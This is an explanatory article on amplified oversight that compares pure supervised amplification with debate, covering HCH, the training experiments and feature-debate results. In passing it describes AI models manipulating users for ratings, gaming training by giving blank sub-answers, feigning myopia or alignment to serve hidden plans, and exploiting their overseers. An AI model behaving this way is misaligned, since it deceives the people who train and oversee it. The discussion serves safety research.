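# Pure supervised amplification and debate: two ways to build an overseer from a human who consults a model

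## What it means for an overseer to consult a model

In AI safety research, an overseer produces the training signal for an AI model or checks the model's behaviour. The overseer is usually a person or a simple program, such as the scoring rules of a game. An amplified overseer is a person who can ask an AI model questions while doing this job, often the same model they are supervising. The aim is to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided.

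Pure supervised amplification and debate are two ways to build such an overseer. Pure supervised amplification trains the model to copy the answers that a person reaches with the model's help. Debate trains two copies of the model to argue against each other, and a person decides which one won. Researchers at OpenAI published the founding papers on both in 2018.

### The missing training signal

A model learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In supervised learning, the signal comes from examples of correct output, and training brings the model's output closer to those examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the signal is a reward, a number the model receives for what it tries rather than an example to copy, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely.

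*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal can come from. The examples in this table are from that paper.

| | A program can supply the signal | A person can supply the signal | Beyond what one person can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
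| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A single person can neither do the tasks in the right-hand column nor take in enough information to judge an attempt at them. Setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network are other examples. It may be possible to wait for results, such as economic growth some years after a policy decision, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for these tasks.

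Developers often pick a proxy instead, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. User satisfaction, for example, is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a model trained with RL to maximise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the same gap as a series of steps. A person can demonstrate some behaviour, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other behaviour, such as a robot's backflip, is beyond what a person can demonstrate, but they can recognise when it goes well. Answers with a flaw too subtle for the person to notice are harder still. A second model could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to judge the criticism, which may have a flaw of its own, and this process has no obvious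 stopping point.

People already find some oversight work hard. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, factual accuracy and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three unassisted raters, voting, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so these figures are not a fair comparison of people and AI in general. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on another 15.5%. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. A person and a model together could therefore judge better than either alone, given a good way to combine their answers.

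### One consultation

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Amp, short for "amplification", takes a model and returns a question-answering team made up of that model and a person. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for much the same procedure, where X is the model and H can call on several copies of it.

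In their version H works by delegation. H reads a question Q and thinks of a sub-question Q₁, a smaller question whose answer would help. M answers it with A₁. H then asks Q₂, perhaps in the light of A₁, and carries on for a fixed number of rounds, k. At the end H writes the final answer A. In symbols:

Aᵢ = M(Qᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

A = H(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ)

Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate what people think of such designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available. It could learn to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, except that each new data point takes ten years to arrive. H therefore breaks the question up and asks M:

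- Which design is more useful?
- Which costs more in total?
- What risks or problems does each one have?

Suppose M replies that the first design carries more passengers, that the second is cheaper, and that the first relies on a bridge that sometimes floods. H still has to decide how much money the extra capacity is worth and whether the bridge is an acceptable risk. These are value judgements, and H makes them when combining the replies. Christiano and colleagues rely on this because nobody has written down what a good transit system is, so the only definition available is the one implicit in how H combines the replies. They hope that M will learn those values along with the skill.

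If H doubts the reply about cost, H can break that question into smaller ones too. H might ask M what comparable projects cost and how this one differs, how much disruption construction will cause, and what it would cost to borrow the money. A separate copy of M can answer each question, and H never has to hold the entire plan in mind.

Consulting a model is only worthwhile if H with several copies of M does better than a single copy of M answering directly. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the result still gives M a signal to improve from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team would find hard to divide.

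Hubinger notes that M can save human time by standing in for H on a fixed fraction of questions, or mainly on those where M is confident, while the person answers the rest.

A person with a model does not always judge better than a person without one. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But the raters became much worse at catching the model's errors, which is what an overseer is for. On questions that the assisting model had got wrong in a separate test, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini.

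The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the drop. Neither procedure quite matches the delegation that Christiano and colleagues describe. In the transit example, H decides what to ask, but here Gemini, not the rater, chose the subtasks. On one dataset it had already filled in 96% of them, so people mostly read over its work.

### Answers, ratings and inspections

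Hubinger's overview uses Amp(M) in three ways, which are worth distinguishing because the same H and M can serve in any of them.

*Supplying answers to copy.* H and M answer the transit question together. The question and final answer become a training example, and M learns to produce that answer without the sub-questions. This is pure supervised amplification, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification, and it gives M no reward to maximise.

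*Supplying judgements to reward.* Here M first recommends, say, the second design. H then consults M about the recommendation and rates it, and RL steers M towards recommendations that earn high ratings. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification. It suits work that is easier to check than to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second model can point to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

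*Inspecting the model.* The team of H and M can also look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in M, using tools that examine its internal workings or inputs designed to provoke such behaviour. The team is then asking something like whether M would ever recommend a transit design that it had reason to think dangerous, rather than which design is better. A developer can run these inspections periodically as a check, or train M on their results.

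Debate falls under the second use, since M's reward depends on a human verdict, but it adds an opponent. The two debaters play a zero-sum game, in which one's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit from agreeing on a lie. The model trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go this way.

A designer hopes the debate game will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every such equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They do not claim to have shown this for human judges, and treat it as a question for experiment.

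### Where the comparison comes from

OpenAI announced debate before amplification. Its web post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which shares the paper's title, appeared on 3 May, and *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) followed on 22 October. The idea of amplification came first, though. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving also credits AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, and the debate paper has a section on what it calls the "approximate equivalence" of the two methods.

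In a 2019 footnote, Evan Hubinger placed pure supervised amplification and debate on a single scale. He was discussing how an amplified version of a model might inspect that model for unacceptable behaviour, and he noted that the amplification step could be either method or anything in between. For simplicity, he mostly had the supervised case in mind, in which a human answers a question and can consult the model. Seen this way, debate is another form of consultation, in which the human hears two copies of the model dispute an answer instead of questioning the model directly.

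The vocabulary has since widened. Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for a family of methods that aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited opportunity to reflect on it. These methods include model-written critiques, debate, iterated amplification (the general scheme to which pure supervised amplification belongs) and recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on simpler problems help people train models for harder ones. Shi and colleagues treat "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" as the same thing. Amp(M) is a narrower notion, since it refers to one human-and-model team and its answers to questions.

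Pure supervised amplification and debate differ in who picks the sub-questions. In amplification, H or a model trained to imitate H picks them. In debate, the debaters choose which point to contest, and the human considers that point.

The model also learns to match the answer of Amp(M) under amplification, whereas in debate it learns to win. Christiano and colleagues see the largest conceptual difference in who answers the sub-questions. Under amplification, a copy of M that estimates the construction cost of a transit design only has to get that estimate right. A debater who gives the same estimate has already taken a side on which design is better, and its training rewards it for defending that side.

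Finally, the two methods differ in how much each piece of feedback covers. Amplification gives feedback on each step, so every question M learns to answer has its own target. A debate ends in one verdict on the whole exchange, so which statements helped and which did harm has to be inferred from that verdict during training. Irving and colleagues write that a designer can adjust each of these features in either direction.

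## Pure supervised amplification: training a model to copy the human who consults it

In pure supervised amplification, a model helps a person answer questions and learns to copy the answers, which makes it more useful for the next questions. This cycle has to start from an untrained model and run without asking a person for millions of answers. Christiano and colleagues built a version that does both and tested it on five small algorithmic problems.

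### The training loop

The loop draws its questions from a distribution D, which fixes how often each kind of question comes up. To save the human H's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. Four processes then run at once:

1. H answers a question Q from D with help from the model M. The system stores the transcript τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), which holds each sub-question, each of M's replies and H's final answer A.
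2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning the sub-questions and the final answer. The replies A₁ to Aₖ come from M, so H′ does not have to predict them.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a fresh stream of questions with M's help. The system keeps only the pairs (Q, A).
4. M learns to produce A when it receives Q alone.

H′ only has to split questions and combine replies, which is easier than M's job of solving whole tasks, so it should need much less data. The first two processes still have to run throughout training, because H reacts to M's replies. As those replies change from near-random text to useful answers, H's behavior changes too, and H′ has to keep learning it.

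M writes its answer one symbol at a time. If A consists of the symbols a₁, …, aₙ and θ stands for M's parameters, the usual supervised loss for a model of this kind is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

averaged over questions from D. The loss is low when M gives a high probability to exactly the answer that H′ reached with M's help. Nothing in the formula measures whether that answer is true, or whether anybody likes it.

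Hubinger gives a more general form in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, where the loss is a distance d between two pieces of natural language:

L = d(M(Q), Amp(M̄)(Q))

Although the choice of d hardly matters when the answer is a single number, it is important for a transit recommendation, because two recommendations can share few words but mean the same thing, or differ only by a "not" and mean the opposite.

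M̄ is a slowly updated copy of M. In the 2018 experiments, H′ consulted a copy whose parameters were averaged over about 1,000 training batches (a batch is the group of examples M processes before each update). Without the copy, every change in M would immediately change the target that M is trained to match. Averaging seemed to make training more stable in early trials, and it did not noticeably slow learning. Q-learning, an older RL method, uses a similar copy called a target network.

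Christiano and colleagues compare the whole loop to AlphaZero, in which a search program looks several moves ahead and so plays better than the neural network alone. The network learns to copy the search, and the search then uses the improved network. But amplification has no outside check like the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

### From single look-ups to the thirteenth power

The simplest of the five tasks shows how the loop starts. A permutation σ maps each number in a list to a number in the same list, with no two mapped to the same number. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the number reached by starting at x and applying σ k times, where k is now an exponent between 2 and 63. H never sees the whole permutation but can look up one step at a time. These look-ups are always correct and don't involve M.

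H splits the question by halving the exponent:

σ²ᵐ(x) = σᵐ(σᵐ(x))

σ²ᵐ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵐ(σᵐ(x)))

Take a permutation of eight numbers that runs 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 and back to 1, and let the question be σ¹³(1). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the rule for odd powers gives σ¹³(1) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1))). H proceeds as follows:

- H asks M for σ⁶(1), and M replies 3.
- H asks M for σ⁶(3), and M replies 8.
- H looks up σ(8), finds 5, and gives 5 as the final answer.

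M can help here only if it can already compute sixth powers. It learned to do so from earlier pairs, in which H split σ⁶(1) into σ³(σ³(1)) and M supplied σ³(1) = 2 and then σ³(2) = 3. H can compute cubes without M. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, σ³(1) is σ(σ(σ(1))), which H finds with three look-ups that give 4, 7 and 2.

Computing the thirteenth power in full takes two sixth powers, four cubes and thirteen look-ups, which is no quicker than following the arrows thirteen times. Christiano and colleagues note that none of their decompositions makes an efficient program if run directly. But the training loop never runs the full tree. Producing each pair (Q, A) takes only one level of splitting, because M answers the subquestions directly instead of splitting them further.

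M therefore learns low powers first and then higher ones. H′ soon gets squares and cubes right on its own, and M learns to copy those answers. H′ can then use M to answer powers 4 to 7, which M learns to copy next, followed by 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. When the researchers plotted accuracy at each level, M was always less accurate than the H′-and-M team it was copying. The team did slightly worse at each level than M did one level down, because it needs several of M's replies to be right at once. If M gets 99% of sixth powers right and its errors are independent, the team will get about 98% of thirteenth powers right, so small errors can build up across levels.

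M can learn to give the same answers without following the steps that produced its examples. In the permutation above, every number returns to its starting place after eight steps, so M could learn that the thirteenth power equals the fifth. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often possible but much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

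### The five tasks and their cost

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Halve the exponent | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by way of other variables? | Look up its definition and evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0 ∗ ∗ 1 ∗ 0? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
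| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, ask for its distance to y, and add one | 24,000 |

Problem sizes rose from 8 to 64, increasing each time M matched at least 85% of the answers in its training pairs. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. The researchers had not expected amplification to be faster, since it is meant for tasks where nobody has the true answers.

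The larger difference was how much each method needed from an expert. Ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, hundreds of times fewer. M still trained on a vast number of examples, but H′ produced them. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar gap on realistic tasks, because splitting a question with M's help is never harder than answering it without M. They also expect those tasks to need many more queries, since predicting a real person might take a good language model.

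Generating the training pairs roughly doubled the computation per question. The system calls M and H′ between three and ten times to produce one pair, then trains on that pair about ten times before discarding it, so producing a pair takes about as much computation as training on it. A second machine produced the pairs in parallel, which kept the running time the same. The researchers also asked many questions about the same permutation or network so that M processed that background only once, which made training about ten times faster.

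A hand-coded program, not a person, played H in all of these experiments. It split every question perfectly because the researchers had chosen tasks with a known way to split them. The results are good evidence that the loop can be stable and can learn with no outside measure of success. But they provide no evidence that people can break up questions about economic policy, or that H′ could learn to imitate them when they do. Later work with language models began to test this.

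D also had to cover every sub-question that H might ask, as well as the questions of interest. If the researchers had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63 in the permutation task, about half would have been 32 or more and only 3% would have been squares or cubes, which all the higher powers depend on. They instead picked the exponent's length in binary first, so that squares and cubes made up a fifth of the questions. For a real problem, the designer has no ready list of these sub-questions. Someone who wants advice on transit systems would also have to train M on construction costs, interest rates, commuting habits and whatever else H turns out to ask about.

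### The tree that perfect copying would reproduce

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes the first few rounds of the loop using a person called Hannah. A first model is trained to copy Hannah. Hannah then answers questions with that model's help, which is roughly like consulting copies of herself, and a second model is trained to copy the answers she gives this way. When Hannah consults the second model, she is in effect consulting copies of herself who can each consult further copies, so every round adds a layer to the tree of consultations.

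Training may eventually reach a fixed point, where the model gives the same answers as the team it belongs to, so that M = Amp(M) and further copying changes nothing. Christiano named this fixed point HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", in a piece he wrote in January 2016 and later posted on LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He defines it through a machine that answers any question exactly as a man called Hugh would if Hugh could consult that machine. He considered HCH the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

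No real model will match HCH exactly because, as Hubinger points out, M would need unlimited training data, size and training time. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* uses chess to show how far short a real model may fall. An unlimited tree of people could play perfect chess by assigning someone to every possible continuation of the game. A trained model has to answer quickly, so it can match the tree only on tasks where a shortcut exists, which rules out perfect chess.

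Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, then every copy of Hugh does the same and none of them answers it. One reply was that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the others into smaller ones, as H does with the thirteenth power. The recursion then ends at questions Hugh can answer without help, and each copy returns its answer to the copy that asked.

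Another reader noticed that M = Amp(M) may have more than one solution. Suppose some text is so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. A machine that always prints that text is also a solution, because Hugh consults it, reads the text and gives it as his own answer. paulfchristiano agreed that when questions do not keep getting smaller, the choice of human does not determine a unique HCH. He wrote that designers would have to rule out the bad solutions themselves and should not count on the method to find the right one.

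The shortest-path task has this circular form. When H is asked for the first point on the path from x to y, it asks M the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from M again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks that both suggestions are neighbours of x. If they are, it keeps the one that is closer to y according to M. The circularity did no harm in the experiments, probably because H can check links in the network for itself. Someone who asks M for the most serious risk in a transit design may have no comparably reliable way to check the answer.

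### Whether HCH would be safe and capable

The main argument for HCH's safety is that it consists only of people. Hubinger reasons that developers can choose those people and tell them how to work. They should therefore be able to ensure that any pursuit of goals in the system comes from the people themselves and not from memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are catchy rather than because anyone has judged them to be right. He accepts that the result depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow, and that they might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

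Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a system made up of good people will itself be good. A person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding what it computes. If thousands of people each work for a day, pass on notes and together design a new algorithm that none of them understands, they can't use their good intentions to guide what it does. Critics make a similar point about societies, which often do things that no sensible member would have chosen.

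Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky is that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever output earns the most approval. He wants to combine people in ways that add ability without adding that kind of search, and he agrees that the scheme fails if the people in the tree run one. The remaining disagreement is about whether hard intellectual work can be split into small steps without such a search, which Christiano hoped to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

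As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes instructing the people not to carry out arbitrary computer programs by hand. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, called that misleading, because some versions of HCH might be unable to do complex work any other way. He meant versions that limit what each person may read, because a sufficiently manipulative message could corrupt its reader, who could then pass it on to the rest of the tree. Christiano guessed that a person would probably be safe if they could only ever receive one of 10⁸ possible messages, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. Those figures correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English.

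People who see only ten words at a time are much less useful because, as Wei Dai has pointed out, they know many things that they can apply only when they see the whole task and can't break down into separate instructions. A good translator, for example, draws on the whole sentence. A tree of people who each see ten words would have to follow explicit rules that somebody had devised beforehand, and its reasoning would no longer resemble a person's.

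Safety alone is easy to achieve. For example, a tree whose members were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be harmless but useless. paulfchristiano describes the same trade-off in milder terms, saying that a more cautious human makes the system weaker but more likely to stay true to that human's interests. Hubinger thinks real people with careful instructions are more likely to produce an HCH that is too weak than one that is unsafe, which would make capability the harder problem.

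Estimates of that capability differ widely. One reader asked paulfchristiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions of people on the level below. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do three million years of work. Christiano's rough guess was that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough time to become fluent in calculus.

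Christiano and colleagues offer human organisations as evidence that groups can far outperform individuals. They add that copies of M should be easier to coordinate than employees, since each copy has been trained only to solve the problem it is given and has no career or rivalries. The comparison is imperfect because members of an organisation spend years learning their field and one another's work, whereas everybody in the ten-level tree has a single day. Hubinger also wonders whether a tree of people could solve problems that depend on a flash of insight, which division of labour may not reproduce.

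There is also a gap between HCH and what training produces. In the 2016 piece, Christiano expected that a system built on predicting the human would probably fall short of the underlying model's full ability, while one trained by RL to satisfy the human probably would not. This bears on whether imitation is the right training signal.

### Blank answers and short-sighted training

M helps produce the answers it must then copy, so it can influence how hard its task is. Hubinger, posting as evhub, described this danger in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), a post about how to verify that a model will accept correction. A model that cares about its results on later training steps might answer H's sub-questions with blank text. H would then have to work alone, and M would only need to predict H rather than H and itself together.

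An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose M faces one question now and ten later ones in which H will rely on M's answer to the first. If M gives its best answer each time, H's final answers are rich and hard to predict, so M's loss is 2 on each of the eleven questions, or 22 in total. If M leaves the first answer blank, its loss is 5 on that question, but H's unaided answers to the other ten are simple enough that M's loss is only 1 on each, for a total of 15. A model that minimizes the total loss will therefore give the blank answer, but one that minimizes only the loss on the present question will give its best answer, since 2 is less than 5.

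Hubinger calls the second kind of model myopic, or short-sighted. Its target is a finished piece of text that its output can't change, so it can do well only by matching that text. Myopia is useful as well as safer here, because a model that matches each target as closely as it can will approximate HCH, while one that tries to make its targets easier to match becomes less and less helpful. But Hubinger thinks myopia would greatly reduce what a model can do in value learning, where it tries to work out what people want.

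The loss in the 2018 experiments is already short-sighted, because each update treats A as fixed and doesn't reward M for making later targets simpler. But a loss function only scores outputs, and models with different aims can produce the same outputs during training. evhub warned that a capable model might be "deceptively myopic", behaving as if it cared only about the current question because that served a longer-term plan.

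For this reason, Hubinger wants an overseer to inspect how M works inside, not just its outputs. He expects deceptive reasoning to be hard to find directly, and hopes short-sightedness will be easier to confirm. A model whose goals don't extend beyond the present question has nothing to gain by cooperating now in order to misbehave later, so confirming that a model is short-sighted would rule out this kind of deception. No one had a working test for short-sightedness when he proposed this.

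Two researchers who commented on the 2019 post thought myopia was the wrong property to aim for. Alex Turner suggested a model that penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective, which would remove the incentive to gain power and might limit the model's abilities less than myopia would. Abram Demski objected that a short horizon does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system that optimises only for the next second would use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped it in the other half.

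Demski's example applies most strongly to a model that pursues results in the world over a short period. Hubinger's later definition avoids part of the problem because it defines a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's short-term or long-term consequences. Whether ordinary training produces such models is a separate question.

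Outside researchers give imitation some credit for weakening a model's motive to cheat. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives admittedly subjective ratings of the risk that a model will exploit the AI helpers used to train or check it. It rates imitative amplification low for the model's incentive to do so, high for its ability, and medium for overall risk. It rates debate high for both incentive and overall risk. Irving agreed, in a comment another user posted for him on LessWrong, that amplification seems less adversarial than debate because it is pure supervised learning, but added that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely very heavily on that.

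## Debate: two copies of a model argue before a human

Pure supervised amplification gives the model an answer to copy, whereas debate gives it an opponent to beat. Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob, and their game has five steps:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question, q.
2. Each states an answer, a₀ or a₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, up to a fixed limit.
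4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game differs from a trial or a school debate. Nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters can defend the same answer and neither has to argue for something false. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if it left the opponent's other arguments unanswered. It can also declare the question too hard to settle, but it then has to defend that view against the opponent, because otherwise "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to every question.

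People cannot judge every game the model plays against itself in training, so a second model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most games, much as H′ stands in for H in amplification. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, agreed in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that this predictor would need updating as the debaters improve.

The judge is also a human consulting a model, but does not have to think of the questions and gives a verdict rather than an answer. Barnes told Filan that debate uses the same kind of tree of questions and sub-questions as amplification. The debaters already represent this tree internally, and they follow one path down it, instead of imitating every part, until they reach something a person can check.

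Once the model is trained, a user can stop after step 2 and take its answer, because the purpose of the debates is to provide a training signal. A model that has learned to give answers it can defend should give the same answers when nobody disputes them. A single debate is also weak evidence. As Barnes pointed out, a win means little unless the loser raised all the relevant criticisms.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose to keep debating a system's answers throughout its deployment and to retrain it on the verdicts. They worry that a model might stop playing its best strategies after deployment, either because its tasks have changed or because it only pretended to be aligned during training.

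### The holiday question

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob. Alice then reminds the judge that their passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge favours Alice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bob again.

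The debate ends when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It continues even if the judge feels sure before then, because a judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service.

The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If the debaters had ten options for each of the four statements, there would be 10,000 possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate is informative because both debaters chose their statements to win. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When her best objection fails, the judge can infer that the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves, but can see who won and conclude that the winner is probably the better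 player.

A debater that changes its answer loses. If Alice had abandoned Alaska and proposed Hawaii in her second turn, Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten her original answer. This rule would seem strange to people who learn from each other as they talk, but it makes sense for debaters that know their best arguments from the start. The method depends on that knowledge, because if Bob had never heard of expedited passports, the same judge following the same rules would have picked Alaska.

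### Narrowing a false total to one number

Counting prime numbers is a more exact example. The judge can check whether one number is prime but can't count all the primes in a long range. Suppose Alice claims there are twelve primes from 0 to 31, when there are eleven (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31).

The rules require Alice to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to twelve, or the judge will notice at once, so at least one of them must be false. Bob picks a half with a false number, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

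| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 0 and 0 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 26 is not prime, 27 is | 0 and 0 | 27 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 27 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 9, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done five additions and checked one number. Each challenge halves the range, so a range of about a billion numbers would take only thirty challenges.

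If Alice had answered eleven and given the true counts throughout, every challenge would have led to a number she had described correctly, and Bob could not have won. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the beginning.

The judge's job is easy because Bob has the hard job of knowing, at every step, which half contains the error. The judge never has to know this. In some arguments neither debater can find the error, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments.

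### The central claim

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate why this might be true with a game in which two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine, but anything else they tell the judge may be false.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. His story has to fit more and more facts, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. When the researchers played this game informally, the honest player usually won. To be fair to the liar, they often limited how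 fast the judge could ask for information.

If the claim holds, a false answer loses to an opponent who plays well. A debater who lies could then do better by switching to the truth, so a pair of strategies that includes lying is not a Nash equilibrium. This is the basis for the hope that both debaters will be honest at equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues also hope, though it does not follow from the claim, that self-play can get close to an equilibrium and stay there. Nor does the claim imply their other hope, that models trained with debate will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures. If they were less capable, developers would have a reason not to use debate.

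### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the claim with a simple model called feature debate, in which the world is a list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The correct answer to the question is a number f(w) between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing up to N features each. They can't misreport a feature, because the judge could check it.

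The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is. After the last argument, the judge's belief f̂ is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second debater's payoff is −u₁. The winner is the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief, which may or may not be close to the truth.

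If f depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. If it depends on N + 1, the true answer is no longer guaranteed to win, and in the worst case the winning answer is as wrong as possible.

On some questions, the honest debater can lose because they have more to prove. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, and all ten are. The judge initially gives each part an even chance of being sound, and each debater can make three arguments. The honest debater shows that three parts are sound, while the other makes only irrelevant arguments. The judge's estimate that the bridge is safe rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128, so the debater who called it unsafe wins.

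Other questions can't be settled until the debaters have revealed every relevant fact. One example is whether an odd number of switches are on, since flipping any one switch changes the answer. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge gives each answer a probability of one half until the debaters have revealed them all. If the judge expects nearly all the switches to be off, each one revealed to be on moves the judge from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other.

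A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent then has to use a turn to rebut. The passport objection, for example, had a simple answer, but it would have won the debate if Bob had run out of turns.

Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. The judge's belief can then be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and each argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Both debaters do best by using their strongest arguments. Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 0, about whether a transit design is good. Four points in its favour are worth 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a single point against it is worth 3. The result depends on the length of the debate:

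- With one argument each, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the judge gives the design a 27% chance of being good.
- With four each, the total is 5 − 3 = 2, and the chance is 88%.

Short debates therefore favour the side with the single best argument, and longer ones come closer to reflecting the full evidence. Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing a debate by switching which debater speaks last. If the switch changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

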